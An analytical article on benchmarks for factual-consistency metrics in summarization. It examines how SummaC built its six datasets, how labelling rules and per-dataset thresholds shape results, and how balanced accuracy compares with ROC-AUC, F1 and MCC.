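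A better objection is that the control also removes some real skill. A metric gets no credit for scoring BART above the sequence-to-sequence network, even if it does so because BART makes fewer errors. That ability is needed for choosing between summarizers but not for filtering the output of one, where the partial correlation is the better guide. The partial correlation works poorly on XSum, however, because nearly all the summaries there contain errors, which leaves very little for a metric to rank. In the published sample, only 3 of the pointer-generator's 98 summaries had no error.

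### Which types of error each metric catches

Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors a metric detects by recalculating its partial correlation without one group of errors. The code does this by flipping the human labels for that group, according to the FRANK Benchmark repository. A large drop in the correlation means the metric was good at detecting those errors.

FactCC was the best at catching predicate, entity and circumstance errors, but it caught almost no coreference or discourse link errors. The pronoun swaps in its training data evidently did not help it catch real pronoun errors. The parse-based metric was the best at catching coreference and discourse link errors. BERTScore and ROUGE mainly caught out-of-article and grammatical errors. QAGS did best on errors within a statement. Both question-based metrics failed on coreference and discourse links, possibly because their questions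 are mostly about names and things.

No metric was best at everything, which supports combining them. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) repeated the test with three metrics and kept all three because their strengths differed.

Language models can also classify errors by type. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o separated correct from incorrect sentences with a balanced accuracy of 91.8 percent, but it named the right error type only 52.6 percent of the time, averaged over the seven types, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing. Since the workers often disagreed about types, some of the model's answers that were counted as wrong may be defensible.

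The result also depends heavily on how researchers count errors. GPT-4o identified 44 percent of coreference errors in the tests by Song and colleagues, but only 6 percent in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026). Song and colleagues scored single sentences, whereas Bai and colleagues scored whole summaries and counted each error type in a summary separately, although models tend to name only the most obvious one. They acknowledge that this understates the models' ability. For their main comparison on FRANK, they used a yes-or-no label, on which GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 76.5 percent and GPT-4o 74.4 percent.

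## How SummaC turned six datasets into one yes-or-no test

By 2021, researchers had tested entailment models on CoGenSumm, XSumFaith and FactCC, but the results were impossible to compare because the models and measures differed. The tests used ranking on CoGenSumm, correlation on XSumFaith and balanced accuracy on FactCC. Laban and colleagues thought entailment models deserved another try, and they built the SummaC benchmark to compare them with other metrics on a single task.

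The task is to label each summary consistent or inconsistent with its document. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy as the main score and ROC-AUC as the second. Ranking would not have worked for every dataset, because it requires a consistent and an inconsistent summary of the same document, and some documents have only one kind. Correlation uses five-point ratings and needs no threshold, but it is an unusual way to score yes-or-no answers.

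In the code repository that Laban and colleagues published, one converted FRANK item pairs an article about a woman from Darwin with a summary that calls her a "tv sensation". Its label is 0, for inconsistent. The item also keeps the summarizer's name and FRANK's error type, a wrong discourse link, but neither affects the score.

### The six datasets side by side

| Dataset | Articles | Unit labelled | Annotators | Kappa | Consistent if | Validation / test items | Consistent (%) |
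|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | Sentence | Crowd workers | 0.65 | Labelled correct | 1,281 / 400 | 49.8 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | Words | 3 trained annotators | 0.80 | No intrinsic or extrinsic error | 1,250 / 1,250 | 10.2 |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | Words | 1 trained annotator | – | None of the five accuracy errors | 634 / 634 | 6.6 |
| FactCC | CNN/DM | Isolated sentence | The paper's authors | – | Labelled consistent | 931 / 503 | 85.0 |
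| SummEval | CNN/DM | Whole summary | 3 experts | 0.70 | All three experts gave a 5 | 850 / 850 | 90.6 |
| FRANK | Both | Sentence | 3 crowd workers | 0.53 | Most workers found no error | 671 / 1,575 | 33.2 |

These were the six largest datasets available at the time, with 10,829 items in all. Choosing by size left out the 474 summaries that Wang and colleagues had labelled to test QAGS, though *TRUE* includes them.

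Some of the kappas differ from those in the original papers. XSumFaith's is 0.80 here, but Maynez and colleagues measured 0.67 to 0.73 for agreement on individual words. The higher figure presumably measures agreement on whole summaries, where two annotators can object to different words and still agree.

The last column probably describes only the validation items, at least for some datasets. *TRUE* reports the same 33.2 percent for a version of FRANK with 671 summaries, the exact size of the validation set. CoGenSumm's test set probably differs considerably from its validation set. The validation set's 1,281 items match two sentences for each of the 373 ranking items (746) plus five candidates for each of the 107 articles with mixed candidates (535). The 400 test items match four summaries of each of 100 articles, one from each of the three summarizers that Falke and colleagues compared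 and one that ESIM selected. They found 8, 25, 26 and 29 percent of these incorrect. If this reconstruction is right, 78 percent of the test items are consistent and only 88 items are inconsistent.

### How much of the spread comes from the rules

According to the table, SummEval's summaries are almost 14 times as likely to be consistent as Polytope's. Much of that difference disappears when other researchers convert the same annotations into yes-or-no labels.

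| Dataset | SummaC version (%) | Other conversion | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 6.6 | Fabbri and colleagues ignore badly chosen content | 87.2 |
| XSumFaith | 10.2 | Maynez and colleagues require three matching marks for an error | 23.4 |
| SummEval | 90.6 | *TRUE* also requires three 5s | 81.6 |
| FRANK | 33.2 | *TRUE* takes a majority vote on each sentence | 33.2 |

The two FRANK rules could have given different labels. Suppose each of three workers objects to a different sentence of a summary. Every sentence still has at least two votes in its favour, so the summary passes under the sentence-by-sentence rule. But all three workers found an error, so it fails under the rule that Laban and colleagues describe. Since the percentages are identical, it's likely that such cases were very rare or that both teams used the same rule in practice.

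CoGenSumm and FactCC already had yes-or-no labels, but their percentages of consistent examples also need careful interpretation. CoGenSumm's figure is 49.8 percent because Falke and colleagues picked items that had both correct and incorrect summaries. FactCC's 85 percent applies to single sentences. If errors were independent, only 61 percent of three-sentence summaries would be consistent at that rate (0.85 cubed), close to the 57 percent for whole CNN/DM summaries in FRANK.

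The gap between the two news collections comes from the summaries, not the rules used to label them. In FRANK, where the same rules applied to both, 57 percent of the CNN/DM summaries were consistent, compared with 8 percent of the XSum summaries. Polytope, however, is at the bottom of the list only because of its rule.

### How XSumFaith fell from 23 to 10 percent consistent

The percentages of faithful summaries that Maynez and colleagues published average 23.4, or about 585 of the 2,500 summaries. In the SummaC version, only 10.2 percent, or about 255, are labeled consistent, so roughly 330 summaries changed from faithful to inconsistent without anyone rereading them.

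The drop probably comes from how Laban and colleagues combined the three annotators' marks, which their paper doesn't describe. They count both intrinsic and extrinsic errors as inconsistencies, but this can't be the main reason because the original percentages already count both.

The released data leaves that choice open. The copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, records where each marked passage starts and ends and its error type, but doesn't label the summary as a whole. *TRUE* counts a summary as inconsistent if at least two annotators found any hallucination in it, rather than requiring three matching marks. Under this rule, exactly 10.2 percent of the same 2,500 summaries are consistent. SummaC almost certainly uses this rule or one very close to it.

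An invented summary of the museum article reads, "A burst pipe flooded two storerooms at a state museum in Oslo, the capital of Norway." One annotator marks "state", another marks "the capital of Norway", and the third marks nothing. The summary is faithful by the original rule, because no word has three marks, but inconsistent by majority vote, because two of the three annotators marked something.

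The size of the released file also suggests that the original rule was unusually lenient. The file has 11,185 rows, while the counts in the XSumFaith paper add up to 10,401 marked passages. The other 784 rows are probably judgements in which an annotator marked nothing. Each of the 2,500 summaries was judged three times, so a typical annotator passed only about 10 percent of summaries. The published figure is more than twice as high because annotators who rejected the same summary often marked different words or chose different types.

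The majority rule is closer to the definition of consistency, since the museum summary does contain unsupported statements. But it rejects a summary when two annotators each make a different mistake, and the recheck by Nahum and colleagues suggests that some of the rejected summaries are consistent. The rule also makes scores noisier, because consistent summaries determine half of a metric's balanced accuracy and the test set has about 128 of them, compared with about 290 under the original rule.

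### Odd and even items

CoGenSumm, FactCC and FRANK already had separate validation and test sets. For the other three, Laban and colleagues put even-numbered items in the validation set and odd-numbered items in the test set, to keep the class balance and the mix of summarizers similar in both. As a result, the benchmark measures how well a metric works on summaries like those used to tune it, and is a weaker guide to how the metric would do on a new summarizer.

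The same article can also end up in both halves, depending on the order of the file. XSumFaith has five summaries of each of 500 articles. If the file groups the summaries by article, three of each article's summaries go to one half and two to the other. If it groups them by system, with the articles in the same order each time, an article's summaries are 500 places apart, so their numbers are all even or all odd and they go to the same half. Laban and colleagues do not give the order or discuss shared articles.

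Having the same articles in the validation and test sets does little harm if the validation set is used only to choose a threshold, because a single number can't store facts about particular articles. The overlap could still make the threshold look slightly better than it is. For example, if a metric gives low scores to every summary of a very long article, the threshold will be partly fitted to articles that are also in the test set, but not to new ones.

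The risk is greater for a metric trained on the labels, since it could learn which names and dates are right for an article and then recognize them in the test set. Goyal and Durrett, for example, trained a later version of the parse-based metric on summaries from one of the benchmarks, XSumFaith, so Tang and colleagues left out some of its XSum results.

Several summaries of the same article are not independent tests, and SummEval's 850 test items come from at most 100 articles. Laban and colleagues check whether differences between metrics are significant by bootstrapping, or rescoring the metrics on many random samples of the test items. If they sample individual summaries rather than articles with all their summaries, the scores look more certain than they are.

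### A separate threshold for each dataset

Each metric that outputs a number gets six thresholds, one for each validation set. This can make a large difference. Suppose a metric gives these scores:

| Articles | Every consistent summary | Every inconsistent summary | A threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| XSum | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

With a separate threshold for each collection, the metric classifies every summary correctly. With a threshold of 0.8 for both, it labels every XSum summary inconsistent, so its balanced accuracy is 100 on CNN/DM and 50 on XSum. The average is 75, the highest any single threshold can give.

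Real metrics behave somewhat like this. Tang and colleagues found that, for every metric they examined, the best thresholds were higher on average for CNN/DM than for XSum. XSum summaries are so heavily reworded that even consistent ones get low scores, while on CNN/DM even a small departure from the article's wording may indicate an error.

Separate thresholds are a fair way to test whether a metric can tell good summaries from bad ones within a dataset. But they overstate how well it would do in use, because they assume someone has already labelled hundreds of similar summaries. Tang and colleagues therefore also tested metrics with a single threshold. On CNN/DM summaries by the newest models in their collection, QuestEval then scored higher than the trained SummaC metric, which had led with separate thresholds.

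FRANK is an exception within SummaC because its CNN/DM and XSum summaries share one threshold. A metric can therefore still gain points on FRANK just by distinguishing between the two collections.

A threshold is also less reliable when the validation set has few examples of one class. If the published percentages hold for the validation sets, Polytope's threshold depends on the scores of about 42 consistent summaries and SummEval's on about 80 inconsistent ones, so a few unusual scores could move either threshold noticeably.

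*TRUE* mostly avoids the problem by reporting ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold. When it does set one, it maximizes the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies (the square root of their product). This favours thresholds that work about equally well on both classes. For example, a threshold that correctly classifies 100 percent of one class and 50 percent of the other has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent but a geometric mean of 71 percent. One that correctly classifies 74 percent of each scores 74 percent on both measures, so only the geometric mean favours it.

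### An unweighted mean

A metric's overall score on the benchmark is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracies on the six datasets, so FRANK, with 1,575 test items, counts no more than CoGenSumm, with 400. Equal weighting assumes that the datasets are equally good tests of the same ability. It also gives most of the weight to CNN/DM, because four of the six datasets take all their articles from it.

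The overall score weights the six datasets equally, and the two classes equally within each dataset, so a single summary counts for more when its class is small. If the published percentages of consistent summaries hold in the test sets, Polytope has about 42 consistent summaries and FRANK about 1,050 inconsistent ones. Mislabelling one of those Polytope summaries lowers the overall score by 0.2 points, as much as mislabelling 25 of the FRANK ones.

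## Why balanced accuracy replaced plain accuracy, and what it leaves unsolved

On four of the six SummaC datasets, a program that gives the same answer every time can get at least 85 percent of the labels right. Laban and colleagues therefore scored metrics by balanced accuracy, which gives such a program 50 percent, the same as guessing. But balanced accuracy can be very uncertain when one class is small. It also doesn't show how many of a detector's warnings are correct, and it depends on choosing a good threshold.

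### The formula

If "consistent" is the positive class, as in the SummaC benchmark, each answer falls into one of four groups:

| Human label | Detector answers "consistent" | Detector answers "inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Inconsistent | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A false negative is a false alarm about a good summary, and a false positive is a missed error. Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are right:

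accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP)

Balanced accuracy works out that share for each class separately and takes the mean:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

The share of a class that a detector labels correctly is its recall on that class.

Papers differ on which class is positive. *TRUE* treats inconsistent texts as positive. Luo and colleagues count consistent summaries as positive when they describe the datasets, but inconsistent ones when they discuss ChatGPT's results. Swapping the classes leaves balanced accuracy unchanged but can change other scores a lot.

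### What a constant answer scores

If the published percentages hold in the test sets, SummEval has about 770 consistent and 80 inconsistent test summaries, and Polytope has about 42 consistent and 592 inconsistent ones under the original labels.

| Dataset | Constant answer | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Consistent | 770 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 90.6 | 50 |
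| SummEval | Inconsistent | 0 | 770 | 80 | 0 | 9.4 | 50 |
| Polytope | Consistent | 42 | 0 | 0 | 592 | 6.6 | 50 |
| Polytope | Inconsistent | 0 | 42 | 592 | 0 | 93.4 | 50 |

A detector that correctly labels 80 percent of consistent summaries and 80 percent of inconsistent ones has a plain accuracy of 80 percent on both SummEval and Polytope. It would score higher by labeling every summary consistent on SummEval and every summary inconsistent on Polytope.

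Real metrics can also score high on plain accuracy without being able to tell consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested eleven metrics on nine of the *TRUE* datasets, setting the threshold for each dataset on the other eight. On the XSumFaith summaries, BLEU, a measure of word overlap borrowed from translation, came second with an accuracy of 89.8 percent. Labeling every summary inconsistent would give exactly the same accuracy, and BLEU's ROC-AUC of 49.3 shows that it could not tell the classes apart. The metric with the best ROC-AUC, an entailment model called ANLI, came tenth in accuracy with 73.6 percent. On SummEval, where most summaries are consistent, BLEU's accuracy was only 18.5 percent, so it was probably still labeling nearly everything inconsistent.

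Laban and colleagues also wanted scores that were more uniform across datasets. Plain accuracy is an average of the two recalls weighted by class size, so it changes with the class balance even if the detector's recalls stay the same. Balanced accuracy stays constant in that case. But as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out, it only corrects for changes in class balance. If one dataset has subtler errors than another, the recalls themselves will differ.

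### Noise from the rarer class

A single consistent Polytope summary is worth 1.2 points of balanced accuracy. The standard error shows how much the whole score could vary by chance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for a share *p* measured on *n* items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Balanced accuracy is the mean of two such shares from separate groups of summaries, so its standard error is

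SE = ½ · √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the recalls on consistent and inconsistent summaries, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of summaries in each class. For a detector with 70 percent recall on both Polytope classes, this gives

½ · √(0.21/42 + 0.21/592) ≈ 0.037

The 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points, so a score of 70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 63 to 77. If the same 634 summaries were split evenly between the classes, the margin would be 3.6 points.

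The table gives the margins for all six test sets, again with 70 percent recall on both classes. The class sizes are estimates, and those for CoGenSumm come from the reconstruction of its test set.

| Dataset | Consistent | Inconsistent | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 42 | 592 | ±7.2 |
| FactCC | 428 | 75 | ±5.6 |
| CoGenSumm | 312 | 88 | ±5.4 |
| SummEval | 770 | 80 | ±5.3 |
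| XSumFaith | 128 | 1,122 | ±4.2 |
| FRANK | 523 | 1,052 | ±2.4 |

Labelling more summaries does little to reduce the margin of error in balanced accuracy unless they belong to the rarer class. Adding 592 inconsistent summaries to Polytope would reduce its margin from 7.2 to 7.1 points, while adding 42 consistent ones would reduce it to 5.2.

These margins are probably too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. If a detector passed all 42 consistent Polytope summaries, the formula would give a standard error of zero for that class, implying that the detector's recall was certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, would put the recall between about 92 and 100 percent.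 The formula also doesn't account for several summaries sharing an article.

Comparing two metrics is somewhat easier because both judge the same summaries, so some of the chance variation cancels out. On Polytope, QuestEval scored 7.6 points higher than the trained SummaC metric. A gap between two independent samples would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant, but Laban and colleagues used bootstrapping and found QuestEval's lead significant.

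Wrong labels also distort balanced accuracy more when one class is small. *TRUE* rechecked 100 random examples from its datasets and found 10 wrong labels. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 summaries are consistent and annotators mislabel 5 percent of each class. They will label 140 summaries inconsistent, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect detector would agree with only 68 percent of the "inconsistent" labels and 99 percent of the "consistent" ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 84 percent. With equal classes and the same error rate, it would score 95 percent.

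### How many warnings are correct

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how often a detector's flags are correct, which someone using it to screen summaries needs to know. A detector that is right on 80 percent of consistent summaries and 80 percent of inconsistent ones has a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on both SummEval and Polytope. On SummEval, it flags 64 of the 80 inconsistent summaries but also 154 of the 770 consistent ones, so only 29 percent of its flags are correct. On Polytope, it flags about 474 inconsistent summaries and 8 consistent ones, so 98 percent of its flags are correct.

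In general, if *q* is the share of summaries that are inconsistent,

share of flags that are correct = r₂q / (r₂q + (1 − r₁)(1 − q))

| Summaries that are inconsistent (%) | Correct flags, 80% recall on both classes (%) | Correct flags, 95% recall on both classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 95 |
| 10 | 31 | 68 |
| 5 | 17 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |

As summarizers improve, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false, even if its recalls stay the same. The detector can still be useful as a filter if rejecting good summaries does little harm. On SummEval, 2.5 percent of the summaries that pass the 80 percent detector are inconsistent, compared with 9.4 percent before filtering, but the detector also rejects a fifth of the consistent summaries. On Polytope, a pass is unreliable because only 22 percent of the summaries that pass are consistent.

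Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also make very different mistakes. When Luo and colleagues told ChatGPT to reason step by step, it recognized more than 95 percent of the consistent summaries in SummaC's CoGenSumm dataset. Its balanced accuracy there was 74.3 percent, so it caught at most 54 percent of the inconsistent ones. A detector that recognized 74.3 percent of each kind would get the same score. If both detectors kept these rates on a dataset where 10 percent of summaries were inconsistent, at least 54 percent of the summaries ChatGPT flagged would actually be inconsistent, compared with 24 percent for the other detector. But ChatGPT would miss about half of the inconsistent summaries, and the other detector would miss about a quarter.

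Balanced accuracy is better suited to comparing summarizers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make this case for language-model judges that measure how often other models misbehave. Applied to summaries, if a share *x* of a system's output is inconsistent, the detector will flag

y = r₂x + (1 − r₁)(1 − x)

The measured difference between two systems is then the true difference multiplied by r₁ + r₂ − 1, which is known as Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For example, if one summarizer makes errors in 10 percent of its summaries and another in 30 percent, the 80 percent detector flags 26 and 38 percent. The detector ranks the two correctly, but because J is 0.6, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

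Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this only works if the detector has the same recalls on every system being compared. That is doubtful for summaries. A metric that scores copied text higher may flag more good summaries from a system that rewords heavily, and could then rank that system below one that makes more mistakes.

### ROC-AUC and the problem of choosing a threshold

A badly placed threshold lowers a metric's balanced accuracy but not its ROC-AUC. If a metric gives every consistent summary 0.52 and every inconsistent one 0.51, it misses every error at a threshold of 0.5, but its ROC-AUC is 100 percent.

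Laban and colleagues found that SummaC-ZS, the simpler SummaC metric, outperformed QuestEval by an average of 2.7 points in balanced accuracy (72.1 to 69.4) but by only 0.7 points in ROC-AUC (74.3 to 73.6).

| Dataset | SummaC-ZS minus QuestEval, balanced accuracy | SummaC-ZS minus QuestEval, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | +7.8 | +8.7 |
| XSumFaith | −3.7 | −8.4 |
| Polytope | −8.3 | −11.9 |
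| FactCC | +17.2 | +12.2 |
| SummEval | +6.2 | +6.5 |
| FRANK | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| Average | +2.7 | +0.7 |

Most of the change comes from FactCC, XSumFaith and Polytope, each of which has one small class. Part of it may come from thresholds that happened to work poorly. Laban and colleagues marked SummaC-ZS's overall lead over earlier metrics as significant by balanced accuracy but not by ROC-AUC. The trained SummaC metric came first on both measures.

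*TRUE* covers eleven datasets with yes-or-no labels: five of summaries, three of dialogue, two of fact checking and one of paraphrases. Only five of the eleven, including FRANK, have separate development and test sets. *TRUE* relies mainly on ROC-AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, so no part of the other six datasets has to be set aside to choose one. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of paired faithful and unfaithful summaries, also uses ROC-AUC to avoid choosing a threshold.

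These are some of the *TRUE* results, in percent. Q² is a question-based metric, and the combined score averages ANLI, SummaC-ZS and Q². QAGS is the set of summaries that Wang and colleagues labelled. The last row leaves out the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC-ZS had been trained on one of them.

| Dataset | ANLI | SummaC-ZS | Q² | QuestEval | FactCC | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
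| FRANK | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 82.9 |
| XSumFaith | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |
| QAGS, CNN/DM | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| QAGS, XSum | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 64.9 | 84.8 |
| Average of nine datasets | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 86.0 |

Combining the metrics helped on every summary dataset except XSumFaith, so they seem to make different mistakes. But the choice of score doesn't explain every disagreement between papers. SummaC-ZS has a ROC-AUC of 71.3 on XSumFaith here but 58.0 in the SummaC paper, while QuestEval's scores in the two papers are close, at 65.3 and 66.4. The two teams may have used different versions or settings of SummaC-ZS.

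ROC-AUC doesn't show how hard it is to find a threshold, which a user still has to do. The metrics that Opitz tested averaged 72.3 percent accuracy with thresholds from part of the same dataset, but 64.0 percent with thresholds from other datasets. Q² also moved ahead of ANLI and SummaC-ZS into first place, but this is weak evidence against ROC-AUC because it rests on plain accuracy. When Opitz used kappa instead, Q² and ANLI tied at 0.41.

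ROC-AUC is less useful for a language model that answers only yes or no. If ties count as half, the model's ROC-AUC equals its balanced accuracy. Comparing this with the ROC-AUC of a metric that gives graded scores puts the language model at a disadvantage, since it can't rank summaries that get the same answer.

### F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation

In terms of the four groups of answers, the F1 score is

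F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which class is treated as positive. On SummEval, a classifier that labels every summary consistent has an F1 of 0.95 if "consistent" is the positive class and 0 if "inconsistent" is. Macro-F1 avoids this by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, but it still changes with the class balance.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the labels and the answers, with each coded as 0 or 1:

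MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the labels. Here is how the detector with 80 percent recall on both classes does on each score:

| Score | SummEval | Polytope | Equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, "consistent" positive | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| F1, "inconsistent" positive | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
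| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The choice between macro-F1 and balanced accuracy can change which classifier scores higher. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) report both in *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*. On the XSumFaith summaries, their classifier scores higher than FactCC on macro-F1 (55.5 to 52.1) but lower on balanced accuracy (56.0 to 61.8).

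Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) favour MCC in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* because it is high only when a classifier has good recall on both classes and its positive and negative predictions are both usually correct. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) also prefers MCC to balanced accuracy when one class is extremely rare. On SummEval, 77 more false alarms would lower balanced accuracy by only 5 points, although the test set has about 80 real errors.

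But Chicco and colleagues concede that MCC may not be meaningful if a test set's class balance is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for these benchmarks, because Polytope's balance reversed when researchers changed the labelling rule, and any dataset's balance also depends on which summarizers a team happened to include. MCC does not solve the threshold problem either, since researchers normally calculate it from yes-or-no answers at a fixed or tuned threshold (*SoftMCC*, 2026).

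An example from Collot and colleagues shows how much depends on the purpose. Two judges each check 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a safety rule. The F1 and MCC values here are calculated from their counts.

| Result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Flags that are correct (%) | 32 | 41 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85 | 90 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 81 | 75 |
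| F1, violations positive | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Judges A and B have nearly the same MCC. Collot and colleagues call judge A better, which makes sense for measuring differences between models. But a team that had to review every flag by hand might prefer judge B, which raises about half as many false alarms.

Balanced accuracy also did best in their simulation of 100,000 such choices. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for macro-F1, 68 for accuracy and 62 for F1. But they drew the judges' recalls at random from the whole range, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Researchers choosing between reasonably good detectors might see smaller differences.

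Another option is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what share of flags are correct and what share of errors a detector catches across all thresholds. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not always better than ROC-AUC for rare classes, although many researchers consider it so. Like F1, it changes with the class balance.

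Reporting the recall on each class and the number of summaries in it is more informative than reporting any single score. From these figures, readers can calculate every score in the SummEval and Polytope comparison above and estimate how many flags would be correct at their own summarizer's error rate. Laban and colleagues published only the mean of the two recalls, which is not enough to do either.

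## What an average over the six datasets hides

Laban and colleagues introduced the trained metric SummaC-Conv with the SummaC benchmark. It averaged 74.4 percent balanced accuracy over the six datasets, five points more than QuestEval, the best earlier metric. But each of its six scores differs from that average by more than seven points.

### Results by dataset

| Metric | FactCC | SummEval | FRANK | XSumFaith | CoGenSumm | Polytope | Average |
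|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | 55.0 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| FEQA | 53.6 | 53.8 | 69.9 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Entailment, whole texts | 61.3 | 66.6 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| FactCC classifier | 75.9 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| Parse-based metric | 75.9 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
| QuestEval | 66.6 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 69.4 |
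| SummaC-ZS | 83.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 62.0 | 72.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 89.5 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 74.4 |

SummaC-Conv scores 82 to 90 on FactCC, SummEval and FRANK, but only 63 to 66 on the other three datasets. The average therefore understates its performance on the first group and overstates it on the second.

The name check only detects names in the summary that are missing from the article. It ranks last overall but second on XSumFaith, probably because XSumFaith's summaries contain many added names. QuestEval ranks first on Polytope, where the SummaC labels also count badly chosen content against a summary.

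FactCC has the widest spread of scores, from 53.6 to 89.5, while XSumFaith's run only from 50.8 to 66.4. Both datasets count equally towards a metric's average, but FactCC affects the metrics' ranking more because their scores differ more on it.

### Where the five-point lead comes from

| Dataset | SummaC-Conv minus QuestEval, balanced accuracy | SummaC-Conv minus QuestEval, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
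| CoGenSumm | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| XSumFaith | +4.3 | +3.8 |
| Polytope | −7.6 | −9.8 |
| FactCC | +22.9 | +20.7 |
| SummEval | +9.2 | +7.0 |
| FRANK | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | +5.1 | +4.2 |

The six differences in balanced accuracy add up to 30.4 points, and FactCC accounts for 22.9 of them, or three-quarters. Without FactCC, the mean gap is 1.5 points. The pattern is the same for ROC-AUC, so a badly placed threshold for QuestEval can't be the main reason.

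The 23-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, so SummaC-Conv is much better on this dataset. QuestEval may do badly there because it also measures how much of the article the summary covers, and FactCC's single sentences cover little even when they are correct.

### Did training on FactCC data cause it?

SummaC-ZS keeps only the best entailment score for each summary sentence. SummaC-Conv instead counts how many of the sentence's scores fall into each of 50 ranges and combines the counts using learned weights. Laban and colleagues trained these weights on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples and used a FactCC validation set to choose settings such as the number of ranges.

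Jia and colleagues attribute SummaC-Conv's high FactCC score to this training. So do Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, a study of how consistently language models judge text. The training may have helped, but other results suggest that it was not the main cause:

- The FactCC classifier learned from the same artificial data, and from far more of it, but scored 75.9, which is 13.6 points lower.
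- SummaC-ZS has no trained weights of its own and still scored 83.8, so 17.2 of the 22.9 points were there without the training.
- SummaC-Conv improved on SummaC-ZS by 5.7 points on FactCC but by 8.0 on XSumFaith, whose errors look much less like the artificial ones.

How the metrics divide the text seems to matter more. A standard entailment model scored 61.3 on FactCC when it compared each summary sentence with the whole article. In the QAFactEval paper, Fabbri and colleagues used a similar model, with no FactCC training, to compare summaries with one article sentence at a time, and it scored 89.8. Most FactCC sentences stay close to a single article sentence, so they suit this method unusually well.

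Choosing an entailment model and its training data is also a kind of tuning, though it has attracted less attention. Laban and colleagues tried nine combinations for SummaC-Conv, with averages from 56.4 to 74.4, and made the best one the default. Its score in that comparison is the same as its final test result, so they seem to have chosen it on the test data. For QuestEval, they used the default model and tuned one setting on the validation data. The second-best combination for SummaC-Conv reached 73.0, so the choice probably added little more than a point to its lead.

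### Changing the weights or dropping a dataset

FFLM, the metric Jia and colleagues introduced, uses a general language model and measures, among other things, how much more probable the summary becomes when the model is given the article. It had the best score on CoGenSumm, SummEval and FRANK. Their table doesn't list an average, but the scores for the six datasets average 73.0, which is lower than SummaC-Conv's average.

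The table below recalculates the averages from the published scores. Weighting by precision gives more weight to datasets with less sampling error, which is calculated from the estimated class sizes in each test set.

| Datasets and weights | SummaC-Conv | FFLM | SummaC-ZS | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equal weights | 74.4 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
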